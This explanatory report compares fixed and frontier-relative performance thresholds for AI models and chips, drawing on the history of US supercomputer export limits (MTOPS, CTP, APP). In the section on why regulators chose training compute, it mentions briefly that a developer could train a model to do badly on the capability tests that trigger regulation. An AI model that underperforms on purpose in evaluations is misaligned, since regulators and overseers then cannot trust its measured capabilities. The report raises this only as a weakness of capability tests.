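# Fixed and Frontier-Relative Performance Thresholds in the Regulation of AI Models and Chips

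## What is a performance threshold, and how can it decay?

A performance threshold is a number in a law or regulation that determines which machines or AI models the rule covers. In the 1990s, the United States required licences to export computers above a set speed to many countries. Today, the European Union and several American states place duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 or 10^26 arithmetic operations to train (10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros). Similar thresholds apply to exports of AI chips.

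A threshold set at a fixed number, called an absolute threshold, stays the same until someone changes it, while computing advances quickly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, estimates that the computation used to train notable AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, ordinary products can reach a threshold that only the most advanced model could reach when lawmakers set it a few years earlier. One proposed remedy is a frontier-relative threshold, which is defined by its distance from the most advanced systems of the day (the frontier) and moves as they improve.

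Either way, the number is a proxy for a danger that is harder to measure. Governments want to know whether a foreign army could design weapons on a machine, or whether a model could help an amateur make a pathogen. Finding that out takes experts, time and access to the system, whereas counting operations takes a few multiplications. Heim and Koessler (2024), in a paper also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe the trade-off. With a measure that is easy to take, developers can tell clearly whether a rule applies to them, but a measure closer to the danger targets the rule better. The European Commission faced this choice when it decided which models count as "general-purpose". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, it preferred one compute figure that developers can estimate to a list of tasks or capabilities.

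### Three jobs for one number

Some thresholds exist to deny a capability to a rival. Under export limits, for example, a company may sell freely below the threshold but needs permission to sell above it. Governments have tried this with models as well as hardware. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework put special requirements on "controlled models" above 10^26 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes the aim as keeping leadership in AI with the United States and its allies.

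Other thresholds identify models that deserve scrutiny. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the Commission, test the model, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Heim and Koessler call this use an "initial filter". Models above the threshold are examined more closely, and the results should determine which safeguards the developer must adopt.

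A threshold can also spare small developers. The cost of training is roughly proportional to the number of operations. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024, using rather optimistic rental prices, that the computing for a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million. A high threshold therefore exempts universities and most startups. Transformer's essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes this the main argument for having a threshold. Without one, every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous capabilities, and only the largest companies could pay for them.

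One number often serves several of these purposes, and legislators sometimes add a second because they doubt that one can. California's SB 53 uses 10^26 operations to define a frontier model but reserves its strictest rules for developers with at least $500 million in revenue, according to Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). Revenue measures a company's size directly, so the compute threshold no longer has to serve as a proxy for it.

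### Speed and total

The speed of a chip or computer is measured in operations per second, while training compute is the total number of operations in a training run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format that most AI training uses. Careful writers use FLOP for the total and FLOP/s for the speed, but "FLOPs" is common for both, and even specialists sometimes confuse the two. *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, mistakenly defines training compute as a cumulative number of operations "per second".

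Speed turns into a total once somebody runs the machine. Nvidia's A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second, so in a week at full speed it performs about 1.9 × 10^20, in Heim and Koessler's example. Real training never reaches full speed, and Erben and colleagues correct for that:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each × seconds of training × share of peak speed achieved

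Chips in a training run typically reach between 20 and 60 per cent of their peak speed. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak near 10^15 operations a second. If they ran at 40 per cent of peak, they would have needed about 67 days to reach the model's total of 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Chips half as fast would have taken 134 days, or 67 days if Meta had used twice as many. A limit on chip speed therefore works differently from a limit on training compute. A customs officer can check a chip's speed from its data sheet, but a speed limit only makes a large training run slower or more expensive. A limit on training compute applies to the run, whatever chips the developer used.

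A developer can also estimate the total before switching anything on. Two quantities are enough: the number of parameters (N), which are the adjustable values inside the model, and the number of training tokens (D), which are the word fragments it learns from. To process one token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, 4N. That makes 6N for each token, and over the whole of the training data:

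C = 6 × N × D

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens thus takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. Many large models now use only some of their parameters on each token, and for these N counts only the active parameters.

The shortcut is good enough for most purposes. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compared its result of 3.8 × 10^25 with the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6 per cent. Estimates from hardware and from parameters can differ by up to a factor of two. That hardly matters to legislators choosing between thresholds a factor of ten apart, but it matters a good deal to a developer whose model is close to a threshold.

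Deciding which training compute to count is harder than measuring it. After the main training run, called pre-training, developers refine a model with further training, called post-training. They may also use other models to generate some of its training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, since the later stages usually added only about 1 per cent in 2024. The AI Act's recitals include later training and the generation of synthetic data. The difference is no longer small. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model on post-training.

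### Why regulators settled on training compute

A large part of the threshold's appeal is that regulators can use it early. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before the model exists, but companies plan large training runs carefully, and Erben and colleagues think a developer typically knows one to three weeks before pre-training starts that a model will cross the threshold. A regulator can then ask for precautions, such as security against theft, while training is still under way.

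Compute is also a single number that outsiders can check. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so they could confirm a total without seeing the model or its data. Capability tests are much easier to dispute. Evaluators choose among competing tests, small changes in the wording of a question alter the score, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests that trigger regulation. A developer that cuts compute to stay below a threshold gets a weaker model if its methods stay the same.

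Compute thresholds are useful only if training compute is related to danger. More training compute lowers a model's loss, its error in predicting text, following regular patterns that researchers call scaling laws. Lower loss tends to bring more capability, and a more capable model does more harm if someone misuses it or it fails. Each of these relationships is loose, and Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Some dangerous systems don't fit this pattern at all, because specialised tools can need very little compute. For example, when researchers used MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours.

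A regulator could instead measure loss directly. Kaplan (2026) considered this idea for Anthropic, which makes Claude, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss after pre-training helps forecast how strong a model will be, but a limit on loss alone would miss whatever the model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

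### Two kinds of rule

With C for a model's training compute and T for a fixed number, an absolute rule covers the model if

C ≥ T

A relative rule covers it if

C ≥ k × R(t)

Here R(t) is the reference point at time t, for instance the largest training run so far, and k is a fraction such as 0.1. The same formulas apply to hardware if C is a chip's speed and R(t) is the speed of the best chips on sale.

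An absolute threshold of 10^25 will always cover the model above, which is at 3.6 × 10^25. Under a relative threshold with k = 0.1, coverage depends on the largest run anyone has completed. While that run is 10^26, the threshold is 10^25 and the model is covered. Once somebody completes a run of 10^27, the threshold rises to 10^26 and the model is no longer covered, although nothing about it has changed. To make such a rule workable, Kumar and Manning suggest fixing the reference point at the start of a period, say three months, so that developers know the threshold while they plan.

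Most of the AI rules let an official revise an absolute threshold. It changes only when an official decides to revise it, whereas a relative threshold adjusts automatically according to its formula.

### Over-coverage and under-coverage

Decay is the growing mismatch between what a threshold catches and what its makers meant it to catch. In over-coverage, the line catches ever more systems that it was not meant for. In under-coverage, systems that it was meant for fall below it. What counts as a mistake depends on the job:

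| Job of the threshold | Over-coverage | Under-coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Deny a capability to a rival | Exporters need permission for goods of no military value, or that the rival can buy elsewhere | The rival gets the capability from goods below the line |
| Pick out models for scrutiny | Regulators spend their time on harmless models | A dangerous model goes unexamined |
| Spare small developers | Startups and universities carry duties meant for the largest companies | A rich developer with an efficient model owes nothing |

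A single threshold can be too low for some models and too high for others, and the American figure of 10^26 appears to be both. The Center for Data Innovation cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, far more than the handful the threshold was meant to cover. But Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) adds that he credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms. His statement allows for exceptions, and in a reply on the forum LessWrong, under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more.

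Lowering the threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic has proposed since June, would cover those models and many others. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who advised the Trump administration on AI, objects that this is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 of leading models and would burden smaller developers. In an October post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he had warned that a bill with the 10^25 threshold "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The complaints that the threshold is too high and that it is too low can both be right. If an efficient developer reaches the frontier with 6 × 10^25 operations while an inefficient one uses 2 × 10^26 on a mediocre model, no single value of T covers the strong model and leaves out the weak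 one, so lowering T to cover more strong models also covers more weak ones.

Whether a threshold has decayed depends on its purpose. In July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. This was consistent with the order's purpose, which was to cover future models. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling about every two years in the computing that a dollar buys. At that rate, a training run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $7 million seven years later. Such a fall in price decays a threshold meant to spare small developers, but matters much less for one meant to identify dangerous models. More people can afford a run of the same size, but the lower price doesn't make the resulting model more capable.

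The same ambiguity helps to explain why informed people want to move the current thresholds in opposite directions. In 2025 Erben and colleagues recommended raising the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. They wanted it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and on that view a regulator wastes time on older models that are still above the threshold. Anthropic wants to lower the American threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 so that it covers capable models that were trained efficiently.

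## What happened to the export limits on fast computers?

Before the 1990s, supercomputers were easy to control because there were only a few and American companies built almost all of them, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a background paper for the US Congress. Japan was the other main supplier, and in 1984 the US and Japanese governments agreed to coordinate sales to other countries. In 1992 the US Commerce Department defined a supercomputer as a machine with a composite theoretical performance (CTP) of at least 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters needed a licence to sell one abroad.

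That figure lasted about two years. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a rule from the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, raised it to 1,500. The United States had wanted 2,000, but Japan would not agree to a limit that high.

A larger reform followed in January 1996. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) dropped the word "supercomputer" and sorted every country into one of four tiers. Western Europe, Japan and other close allies (Tier 1) could buy any computer. Countries such as South Korea, Poland and South Africa (Tier 2) could buy machines of up to 10,000 MTOPS without a licence. For about 50 countries that Washington considered riskier, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan (Tier 3), the limit was 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones. Iran, North Korea and other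 states on the US terrorism list (Tier 4) could buy almost no computers.

The table lists these limits as they appeared in the rules the department published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The "general level" is the speed below which most exports needed no licence.

| In force from | General level (MTOPS) | Tier 3, military buyers | Tier 3, civilian buyers | Tier 2 |
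|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 (definition of a supercomputer) | – | – | – |
| February 1994 | 1,500 (same definition) | – | – | – |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| August 1999 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 12,300 | 20,000 |
| January 2000 | 2,000 | 6,500 | 12,300 | 20,000 |
| March 2000 | 6,500 | 6,500 | 20,000 | 33,000 |
| August 2000 | 6,500 | 12,500 | 20,000 | 33,000 |
| October 2000 (announced in August) | 6,500 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 45,000 |
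| January 2001 | 6,500 | 85,000 | 85,000 | no limit |
| March 2002 | 28,000 | 190,000 | 190,000 | no limit |
| December 2003 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 190,000 | no limit |

The general level lagged behind because the United States set it jointly with more than 30 other countries through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group founded in 1996. The members agreed on 28,000 MTOPS in December 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of the Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Items Revisions* (2002) put that figure into American law fifteen months later, when the limit for China and Russia was already far higher. The next increase came a year later. The renamed Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) explains that, after this increase, companies could ship a computer of 190,000 MTOPS without a licence to anywhere except embargoed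 countries.

### How fast did the limits rise?

From 195 in 1992 to 190,000 in 2003, the general level grew 974-fold:

(190,000 / 195)^(1/11) = 1.87

That is 87 per cent a year, or a doubling about every 13 months. The first two figures defined a supercomputer and the later ones served a slightly different purpose, so the civilian limit for Tier 3 is a more consistent series. It stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years after January 1996, then rose 27-fold to 190,000 in 31 months. The average over the whole period of just over six years was about 72 per cent a year.

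Ordinary processors improved more slowly than that. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market chip was rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, according to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktop computers of 2004 between 6,000 and 12,000. Going by the top of each range, speed tripled in four years, or grew by about 32 per cent a year, though this is only a rough figure because the ranges are wide. Over the same four years the Tier 3 limit rose from 28,000 to 190,000, or 61 per cent a year.

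The limit rose faster than processor speeds because officials kept comparing it with machines that had more and more processors. They chose 28,000 MTOPS to be just above the 26,000 they expected a server with eight processors to reach in early 2001. They chose 190,000 MTOPS to match a popular server with 32 Intel Itanium processors. The second server had four times as many processors as the first, but each was only about 1.8 times as fast.

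All of these limits were far below the speed of the fastest computers of the day. In 1999 the record holder was ASCI Blue Pacific, a machine for nuclear weapons research in California with a peak of 3.8 trillion operations a second. Even with the heaviest discount in the CTP formula, that comes to more than a million MTOPS, over 150 times the civilian limit for China that year. Officials raised the limits as mass-market computers got faster, without taking the frontier into account.

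### How CTP worked, and why Gordon Bell mocked it

The 1994 rule sets out three steps for an exporter to calculate CTP. The calculation starts with R, the maximum speed of each computing element (typically one arithmetic unit in a processor) in millions of operations per second. Floating-point additions and multiplications count in full, while whole-number additions and simple logical operations count for a third.

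The exporter then adjusts for word length, the number of bits in the numbers that the element handles:

TP = R × (1/3 + word length / 96)

The bracket equals 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit numbers and 1/2 for 16-bit numbers. TP is the theoretical performance of one element. If several elements work together, the exporter adds them up, starting with the fastest:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + C₃ × TP₃ + …

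The coefficients C are discounts, because processors that share a problem lose time exchanging data. For processors with separate memories and a fast connection, C is 0.75 up to the 32nd processor, 0.60 up to the 64th, 0.45 up to the 256th and 0.30 after that.

Suppose a manufacturer builds a machine from 100 processors, each performing 100 million 64-bit operations a second. The raw speeds add up to 10,000 MTOPS, but with the discounts the CTP is 100 + 2,325 + 1,920 + 1,620 = 5,965 MTOPS. If the buyer instead linked the same 100 processors over an ordinary local network, they would count as 100 separate computers of 100 MTOPS each, because a note in the rule excluded machines connected that way from the sum. That exclusion was sensible in 1994, since without it any office network might have counted as a supercomputer, but it later became the largest gap in the system.

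The computer designer Gordon Bell attacked CTP in 1991, before it took effect. In a magazine column, *If you like pointless exercises*, he proposed reading the "T" in MTOPS as "thing", since the measure mixed arithmetic, logic, word length and what he called "random constants" into a quantity with no physical meaning. No machine could deliver its CTP on a real program. A device that did simple logic quickly on short pieces of data could get the same rating as one built for scientific arithmetic. The final formula still allowed this, but with 16-bit data the logic device needed six times as many operations per second as the arithmetic device.

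Bell worked for a computer manufacturer, Stardent, and was plainly annoyed that the range under discussion, 200 to 1,500 MTOPS, included powerful workstations. But his proposals were practical. He wanted the government to use standard test programs chosen to suit what it was trying to stop, such as weapons design or codebreaking, and to ask manufacturers for a measure that changed over time. He also warned that a foreign buyer could get the speed of a supercomputer from boxes of smaller parts that each fell below the limit.

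GAO criticises the MTOPS measure for depending mainly on a chip's clock rate and leaving out factors such as the time needed to fetch data from memory. It also reports that officials, companies and academics at a December 1997 meeting found that real performance differed from calculated MTOPS by a factor of about two, because computer designs varied so much. That error is tolerable for a limit that later rose almost sevenfold in 17 months. The gap between types of machine was wider. According to the technical afterword to the House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers*, well-tuned programs on a traditional Cray supercomputer ran at 80 to 90 per cent of peak speed, while programs on machines with many ordinary processors typically reached 10 to 20 per cent. Two computers with the same theoretical speed could therefore differ at least fourfold in useful work.

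### Chips, servers and clusters

Ordinary products caught up with the limits in three ways. The simplest was that individual chips got faster. By August 2000, mass-market chips were well above 2,000 MTOPS, which had been the limit for military buyers in China until that January. A desktop computer in 2004 had 30 to 60 times the speed that defined a supercomputer in 1992.

Servers that could hold several processors were a bigger problem, because buyers could add processors after delivery. A company might ship a machine with four processor slots but only one processor installed, which kept its CTP below the limit. The customer could then fill the other slots. *Export Controls* (Johnson 2000), a GAO official's testimony to the Senate, notes that American companies could sell processors of up to 3,500 MTOPS directly to civilian buyers in China and Russia, and that the other main components of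 four- and eight-processor servers were generally uncontrolled.

These servers also explain the separate limits for military and civilian buyers. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) shows that the limits differed because officials had thought servers with eight processors were harder to obtain and assemble than servers with four, rather than because of a judgement about danger. By 2000 officials no longer believed this, and they merged the two limits at 28,000. The distinction had also been hard to enforce. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence rules, and that a Chinese military research institute acquired a Sun Microsystems machine through a distributor in Hong Kong.

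The third way was clustering, in which a user links many cheap computers to work on one problem. In April 1998, Los Alamos National Laboratory assembled a cluster called Avalon in four days from 70 commercially available processors. It cost $150,000 and could reach 37,905 MTOPS, more than five times the civilian limit for China at the time. Specialists at Lawrence Livermore, another nuclear weapons laboratory, told the House committee that networking added only about 10 per cent to the cost of the hardware. They thought any country with the money could have up to about 50,000 MTOPS. By May 1999, advisers to the Commerce Department knew of clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS. One vendor of networking equipment listed customers in 17 foreign countries, including China and India.

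### The test behind the limits

The 1996 limits drew on a study called *Building on the Basics*, which Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart wrote for the Commerce and Defense departments in 1995. Goodman and Wolcott updated it with Patrick Homer in 1998. Their approach compares two speeds. Call A the highest speed that foreign buyers can get whatever the United States does, and B the lowest speed at which military uses worth protecting begin. A limit below A costs exporters sales and denies nobody anything. A limit above B lets the important uses through. So a useful limit has to satisfy

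A ≤ limit < B

If A rises above B, no such limit exists.

In 1996 there was still a narrow gap between the performance of widely available computers (A) and the performance needed for many strategic uses. The bureau expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be widely available within two years, and it found a significant number of strategic uses at 10,000 and above. It set the civilian limit at 7,000. At the 32 per cent a year estimated above for ordinary chips, A would rise from 7,000 to 10,000 in about 16 months. The bureau wanted a policy that would work for 18 to 24 months, but it then did not change the limits for three and a half years.

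By the time the government acted, the performance of widely available computers had passed the level at which important military uses began. According to Johnson, the President's July 1999 report to Congress acknowledged that computers in the newly released range had such uses, including aircraft design, radar and sensors for finding submarines. It concluded that these machines would have needed controls had they not been so widely available. From then on, the limits depended only on which computers were widely available. The 1995 study had also said that some military uses at or above 20,000 MTOPS were so significant that governments should strictly control their spread. The civilian limit reached 20,000 MTOPS in March 2000 and passed it that October.

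Both speeds were harder to establish than the formula suggests. For B, the House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers* (1999) counts 192 American defence applications by the speed of the computers that ran them. Added up from the slowest machines, the counts give the number of applications that each possible limit would have left uncontrolled:

| Limit (MTOPS) | Applications running below it, out of 192 |
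|---|---|
| 2,000 | 61 |
| 7,000 | 85 |
| 10,000 | 93 |
| 20,000 | 123 |
| 30,000 | 170 |

There is no obvious point at which military use begins. Of these applications, 44 per cent fell below the limit of 7,000 MTOPS and 64 per cent below the limit of 20,000. The count also reflects the computers American researchers used, which may have been much faster than they needed. People run their programs on the best machine they have, but many programs will run on a slower one with less detail or a longer wait. Engineers designed the Joint Strike Fighter, then America's next combat aircraft, on computers of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS.

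Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. By the House committee's figures, a basic weapon requires 200 to 400 MTOPS if its designers have test data, while maintaining an advanced weapon without such data requires more than a million. For this use, B depends more on what the buyer already knows than on the computer.

Nobody had defined A. The government rested its case on two terms, "widely available" and "uncontrollable". Johnson told the Senate that neither appeared in any law or regulation, and that the Goodman studies discussed them without measurable criteria. GAO agreed that fast computers were becoming easier to get, but it could not judge whether they had become impossible to control, since that depends partly on how much effort a government puts in. Most of the supply also came from American companies, so the chips were uncontrollable partly because the United States had chosen not to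 restrict them.

### What Congress added

Many members of Congress thought the administration had loosened the limits too much. In November 1997 Congress passed the National Defense Authorization Act for 1998, which added three checks on sales to Tier 3 countries. In the first three quarters of 1998, American companies were due to ship 434 computers in the performance range that the 1996 reform had opened to civilian buyers in China, compared with 23 in all of 1996.

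A company that wanted to export a computer above 2,000 MTOPS had to notify the Commerce Department in advance, even if the sale needed no licence. Within a day, Commerce passed the notice to the departments of Defense, Energy and State. If any of them objected in writing within ten days, the company had to apply for a licence. Otherwise it could ship on the eleventh day.

The government also had to check on computers after delivery. Exporters reported the buyer's name and address and the machine's serial number and speed, and American officials were supposed to visit. China refused such visits until June 1998, when it signed an agreement that let inspectors confirm where a computer was but not what it was doing. By January 2002 the backlog had reached about 700 inspections, some for computers that were no longer fast enough to need a licence.

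The remaining check was that the President had to send Congress a report and wait 180 days before raising the computer speed at which companies had to give notice. The report had to cover whether other countries could supply such computers, every potential military use of them, and how those uses would affect American security.

Computers improved too quickly for a half-year wait before each new notice level took effect. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) announced a notice level of 6,500 MTOPS, which took effect on January 23, 2000. Nine days later, President Clinton announced that it would rise to 12,500. The Federal Register (2000) gives August 14 as the date for that change, and by then the President had already announced a level of 28,000. That level applied for the shortest time, 22 days, from February 26 to March 20,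 2001.

Congress shortened the wait to 60 days in late 2000. The longer wait had given members time to object, but the figure they were reviewing was out of date by the time they finished. For months at a time, companies had to give notice of sales that the administration had already decided needed no licence.

### Were the limits still denying anything?

In 2000 the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, John Warner, asked GAO whether the controls still worked and whether the President had justified the latest increases. GAO's auditors spent ten months on the review and interviewed computer manufacturers and officials at the CIA, the weapons laboratories and four government departments.

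A report concluded in December that the system of export limits was "ineffective". The government was licensing individual machines above 28,000 MTOPS, while foreign users could link uncontrolled machines to reach 70,000. The report includes a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a Tier 3 country. Another Indian institution, which the Commerce Department had blacklisted over the risk that it would help develop weapons of mass destruction, was advertising its own cluster design.

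GAO also found the President's justification inadequate on each point that the 1997 law required. His reports discussed the individual computers that foreigners could buy but left out the speeds that clusters had reached. GAO said that including them would have shown that the controls did not work. The August 2000 report mentioned 22 military uses, whereas the Defense Department's source, the 1998 Goodman study, listed 172 at speeds up to 28,000. Officials had picked three of the study's ten categories and said that they lacked the resources for their own review. On the effect on American security, the President's reports offered only general statements, such as that most of these countries could not make good use of fast computers. But the Goodman study had said that it could not determine which countries could, because its researchers had asked the government and "received few answers".

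GAO's main argument has a weak point. In the same report, GAO calls MTOPS an invalid measure, particularly for clusters, and then uses it to compare clusters with licensed machines. The relevant question was whether a cluster could do the work that made a fast computer worth keeping from foreign buyers.

The House Select Committee under Representative Christopher Cox had looked into clusters the year before, as part of its investigation into how American technology reached the Chinese military. It had no wish to play down the danger, but it was cautious about clusters because nobody had yet demonstrated how much time and effort it would take to adapt significant defence applications to them. The committee relied partly on an October 1997 meeting of government and industry experts. Most of them agreed that some problems ran well on linked workstations, but that for many others a cluster could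 not compete with a purpose-built machine, however much the software was rewritten. They expected a "rogue state" to need several years to write the software, during which the best computers would become about ten times faster.

On this view, export limits may still delay a rival even when clusters exceed them in theoretical performance, because a rival can assemble the hardware in a week and still be years from using it. GAO's own interviews give this some support. Staff at Los Alamos said that clusters were much easier to build than to operate, since without a manufacturer's software people had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand.

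Several things count against it. Some of the companies at the 1997 meeting, such as Silicon Graphics/Cray, sold the expensive machines that clusters competed with. The meeting also took place before Avalon and most of the fast, cheap networks that followed. By 1999 the United States was studying linked processors for three-dimensional simulations of nuclear weapons, one of the most demanding uses. And the machines just above the limit in 2000 were servers full of ordinary processors rather than traditional Crays, and they had some of the same inefficiencies as clusters. A 70,000-MTOPS cluster would have to be 60 per cent less efficient than such a server before it performed no better than a server rated at 28,000 MTOPS. GAO was probably right that the limit no longer denied much, at least for the easier problems, but neither body had evidence of what a foreign laboratory could do with a cluster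 on the hardest ones.

GAO recommended that a panel of experts look for better ways to protect American security, and that the Defense Department work out how to counter whatever rivals gained from faster computers. The Energy Department agreed with the first recommendation. Commerce and Defense replied that they were already studying such questions, but provided no documents when GAO asked for them.

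A month later, the administration accepted the argument about clusters but drew the opposite conclusion. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) cited the speeds people could reach by linking personal computers as a reason to triple the limit to 85,000, just above the best clusters GAO had described. President Clinton, in his last days in office, said he would rather end the controls on fast computers altogether, because no meaningful standard for them existed, but that the 1997 law prevented it.

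President Bush's administration more than doubled the limit again in March 2002, to accommodate the Itanium server. The Bureau of Export Administration (2002) overlooked one of the paragraphs containing the old figure and had to publish a correction. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1997 requirements. The CTP limits therefore stayed in place until 2006, when a new formula replaced them.

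## Did new formulas, reviews or indexing repair those limits?

By the early 2000s most people who had studied the computer limits wanted to abandon MTOPS, but in 2003 McLoughlin and Fergusson found "no consensus as to what should replace MTOPS, if anything". GAO and the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, each listed technical alternatives. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, thought no single figure could measure a modern computer system and wanted to end the controls altogether.

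Every alternative to MTOPS had a drawback. Officials could have classified computers by the processors inside them, but specialists had not agreed on a definition of a processor. They could have restricted the switches and cables that join machines into a cluster, but buyers could get those cheaply from other countries. Or they could have judged each country by the quality of its computer networks, which the country might improve after the sale. Defenders of MTOPS answered that a flawed measure was better than none, as long as every company could apply it to every kind of computer.

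### The formula of 2006

In 2004 the Defense and Energy departments compared the government's computing needs with the results of benchmark tests. They concluded that the machines most worth controlling were expensive, specially ordered systems, and that CTP poorly distinguished these from racks of ordinary processors. The United States proposed a replacement, adjusted peak performance (APP), in April 2005. The Wassenaar members accepted it that December, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) added it to American rules in April 2006.

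The bureau argued that CTP was hard to calculate and ranked computers badly, while clusters of ordinary machines kept growing. The rankings were bad because CTP counted operations on short numbers, and cheap processors had acquired special circuits for those operations to handle sound and video. The bureau estimated that this exaggerated these processors' value for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. CTP also arguably underrated vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and which the government considered more useful for military research.

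APP counts only additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + W₃ × R₃ + …

R is a processor's peak speed in trillions of these operations per second (teraflops). W is a weight of 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other kind. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), and the new limit was 0.75 WT.

Suppose a manufacturer sells a cluster of 200 ordinary processors, each with a peak of 10 billion operations a second, or 0.01 teraflops. Its APP is 200 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.6 WT, so the company can ship it to China without a licence. If the processors were vector processors of the same speed, the APP would be 1.8 WT and the company would need a licence. CTP didn't distinguish between the two types, so with a fast connection between the processors, either cluster would have rated about 1.05 million MTOPS, more than five times the old limit of 190,000.

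The example also shows how much the government loosened the controls when it changed the formula. With processors of this speed, the CTP limit allowed a machine with up to 25 processors, while the APP limit allowed 250 ordinary processors or 83 vector processors. Even before the change, the controls affected few sales. In the 2005 fiscal year, the Commerce Department approved 13 licence applications for fast computers, worth nearly $4.4 million, while American companies exported computers worth about $46.5 billion.

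Officials chose the weight of 0.9 after studying real programs and Linpack, a standard test in which a computer solves a large set of equations. The bureau called 0.3 a "rough approximation" of how ordinary machines performed by comparison. A ratio of three to one was a reasonable guess, since the House committee's figures implied a gap of at least four to one. But APP still measures theoretical peak speed, as CTP did, and that was one of Gordon Bell's objections to CTP. The bureau had considered formulas that included the speed of a machine's memory or internal connections, but rejected them because they raised problems of definition or required more confidential data from manufacturers.

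The 0.75 WT limit depended partly on what China could already build. The bureau cited Chinese clusters of ordinary machines in the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest computers, as evidence that this much computing power was available abroad. The limit was again far below the frontier. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, an IBM machine held the record in January 2005, at 92 teraflops. Counted as a non-vector system, it would rate about 28 WT, or 37 times the limit.

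APP gave officials a better way to rank computers that companies shipped as finished products. It did little to stop a buyer from assembling a cluster from separate parts, each far below 0.75 WT. The new limits were also fixed numbers, and some left very little room for growth. For software and technology related to computers, the Wassenaar members set a limit of 0.04 WT, based on manufacturers' forecasts of the chips they would make at the end of 2007. The bureau's example was an Itanium chip with an APP of 0.0384 WT, only 4 per cent below the limit. If chips kept improving at the 32 per cent a year estimated earlier, they would pass the limit in less than two months.

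The bureau merely converted some old limits to new units. Since at least 1994, the United States had controlled exports to Iran and Syria of computers rated at 6 MTOPS or more, about the speed of an Intel 386, a desktop processor from the 1980s. The bureau applied the new formula to a 386, rounded up and set the equivalent limit at 0.00001 WT. Nobody had reconsidered the limit in light of what computers could now do, although it may suit a government that wants to deny an embargoed country almost every computer.

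### How long did reviews take?

The *Export Administration Act of 1979* required the Commerce Department to review its list of controlled goods at least every three years where the United States shared the controls with other countries, and every year otherwise. But new generations of computer technology sometimes arrived less than two years apart, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), so a product could appear and become outdated between three-year reviews. Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994), in *High-Performance Computing*, warned that details of the rules could be obsolete before the government published them.

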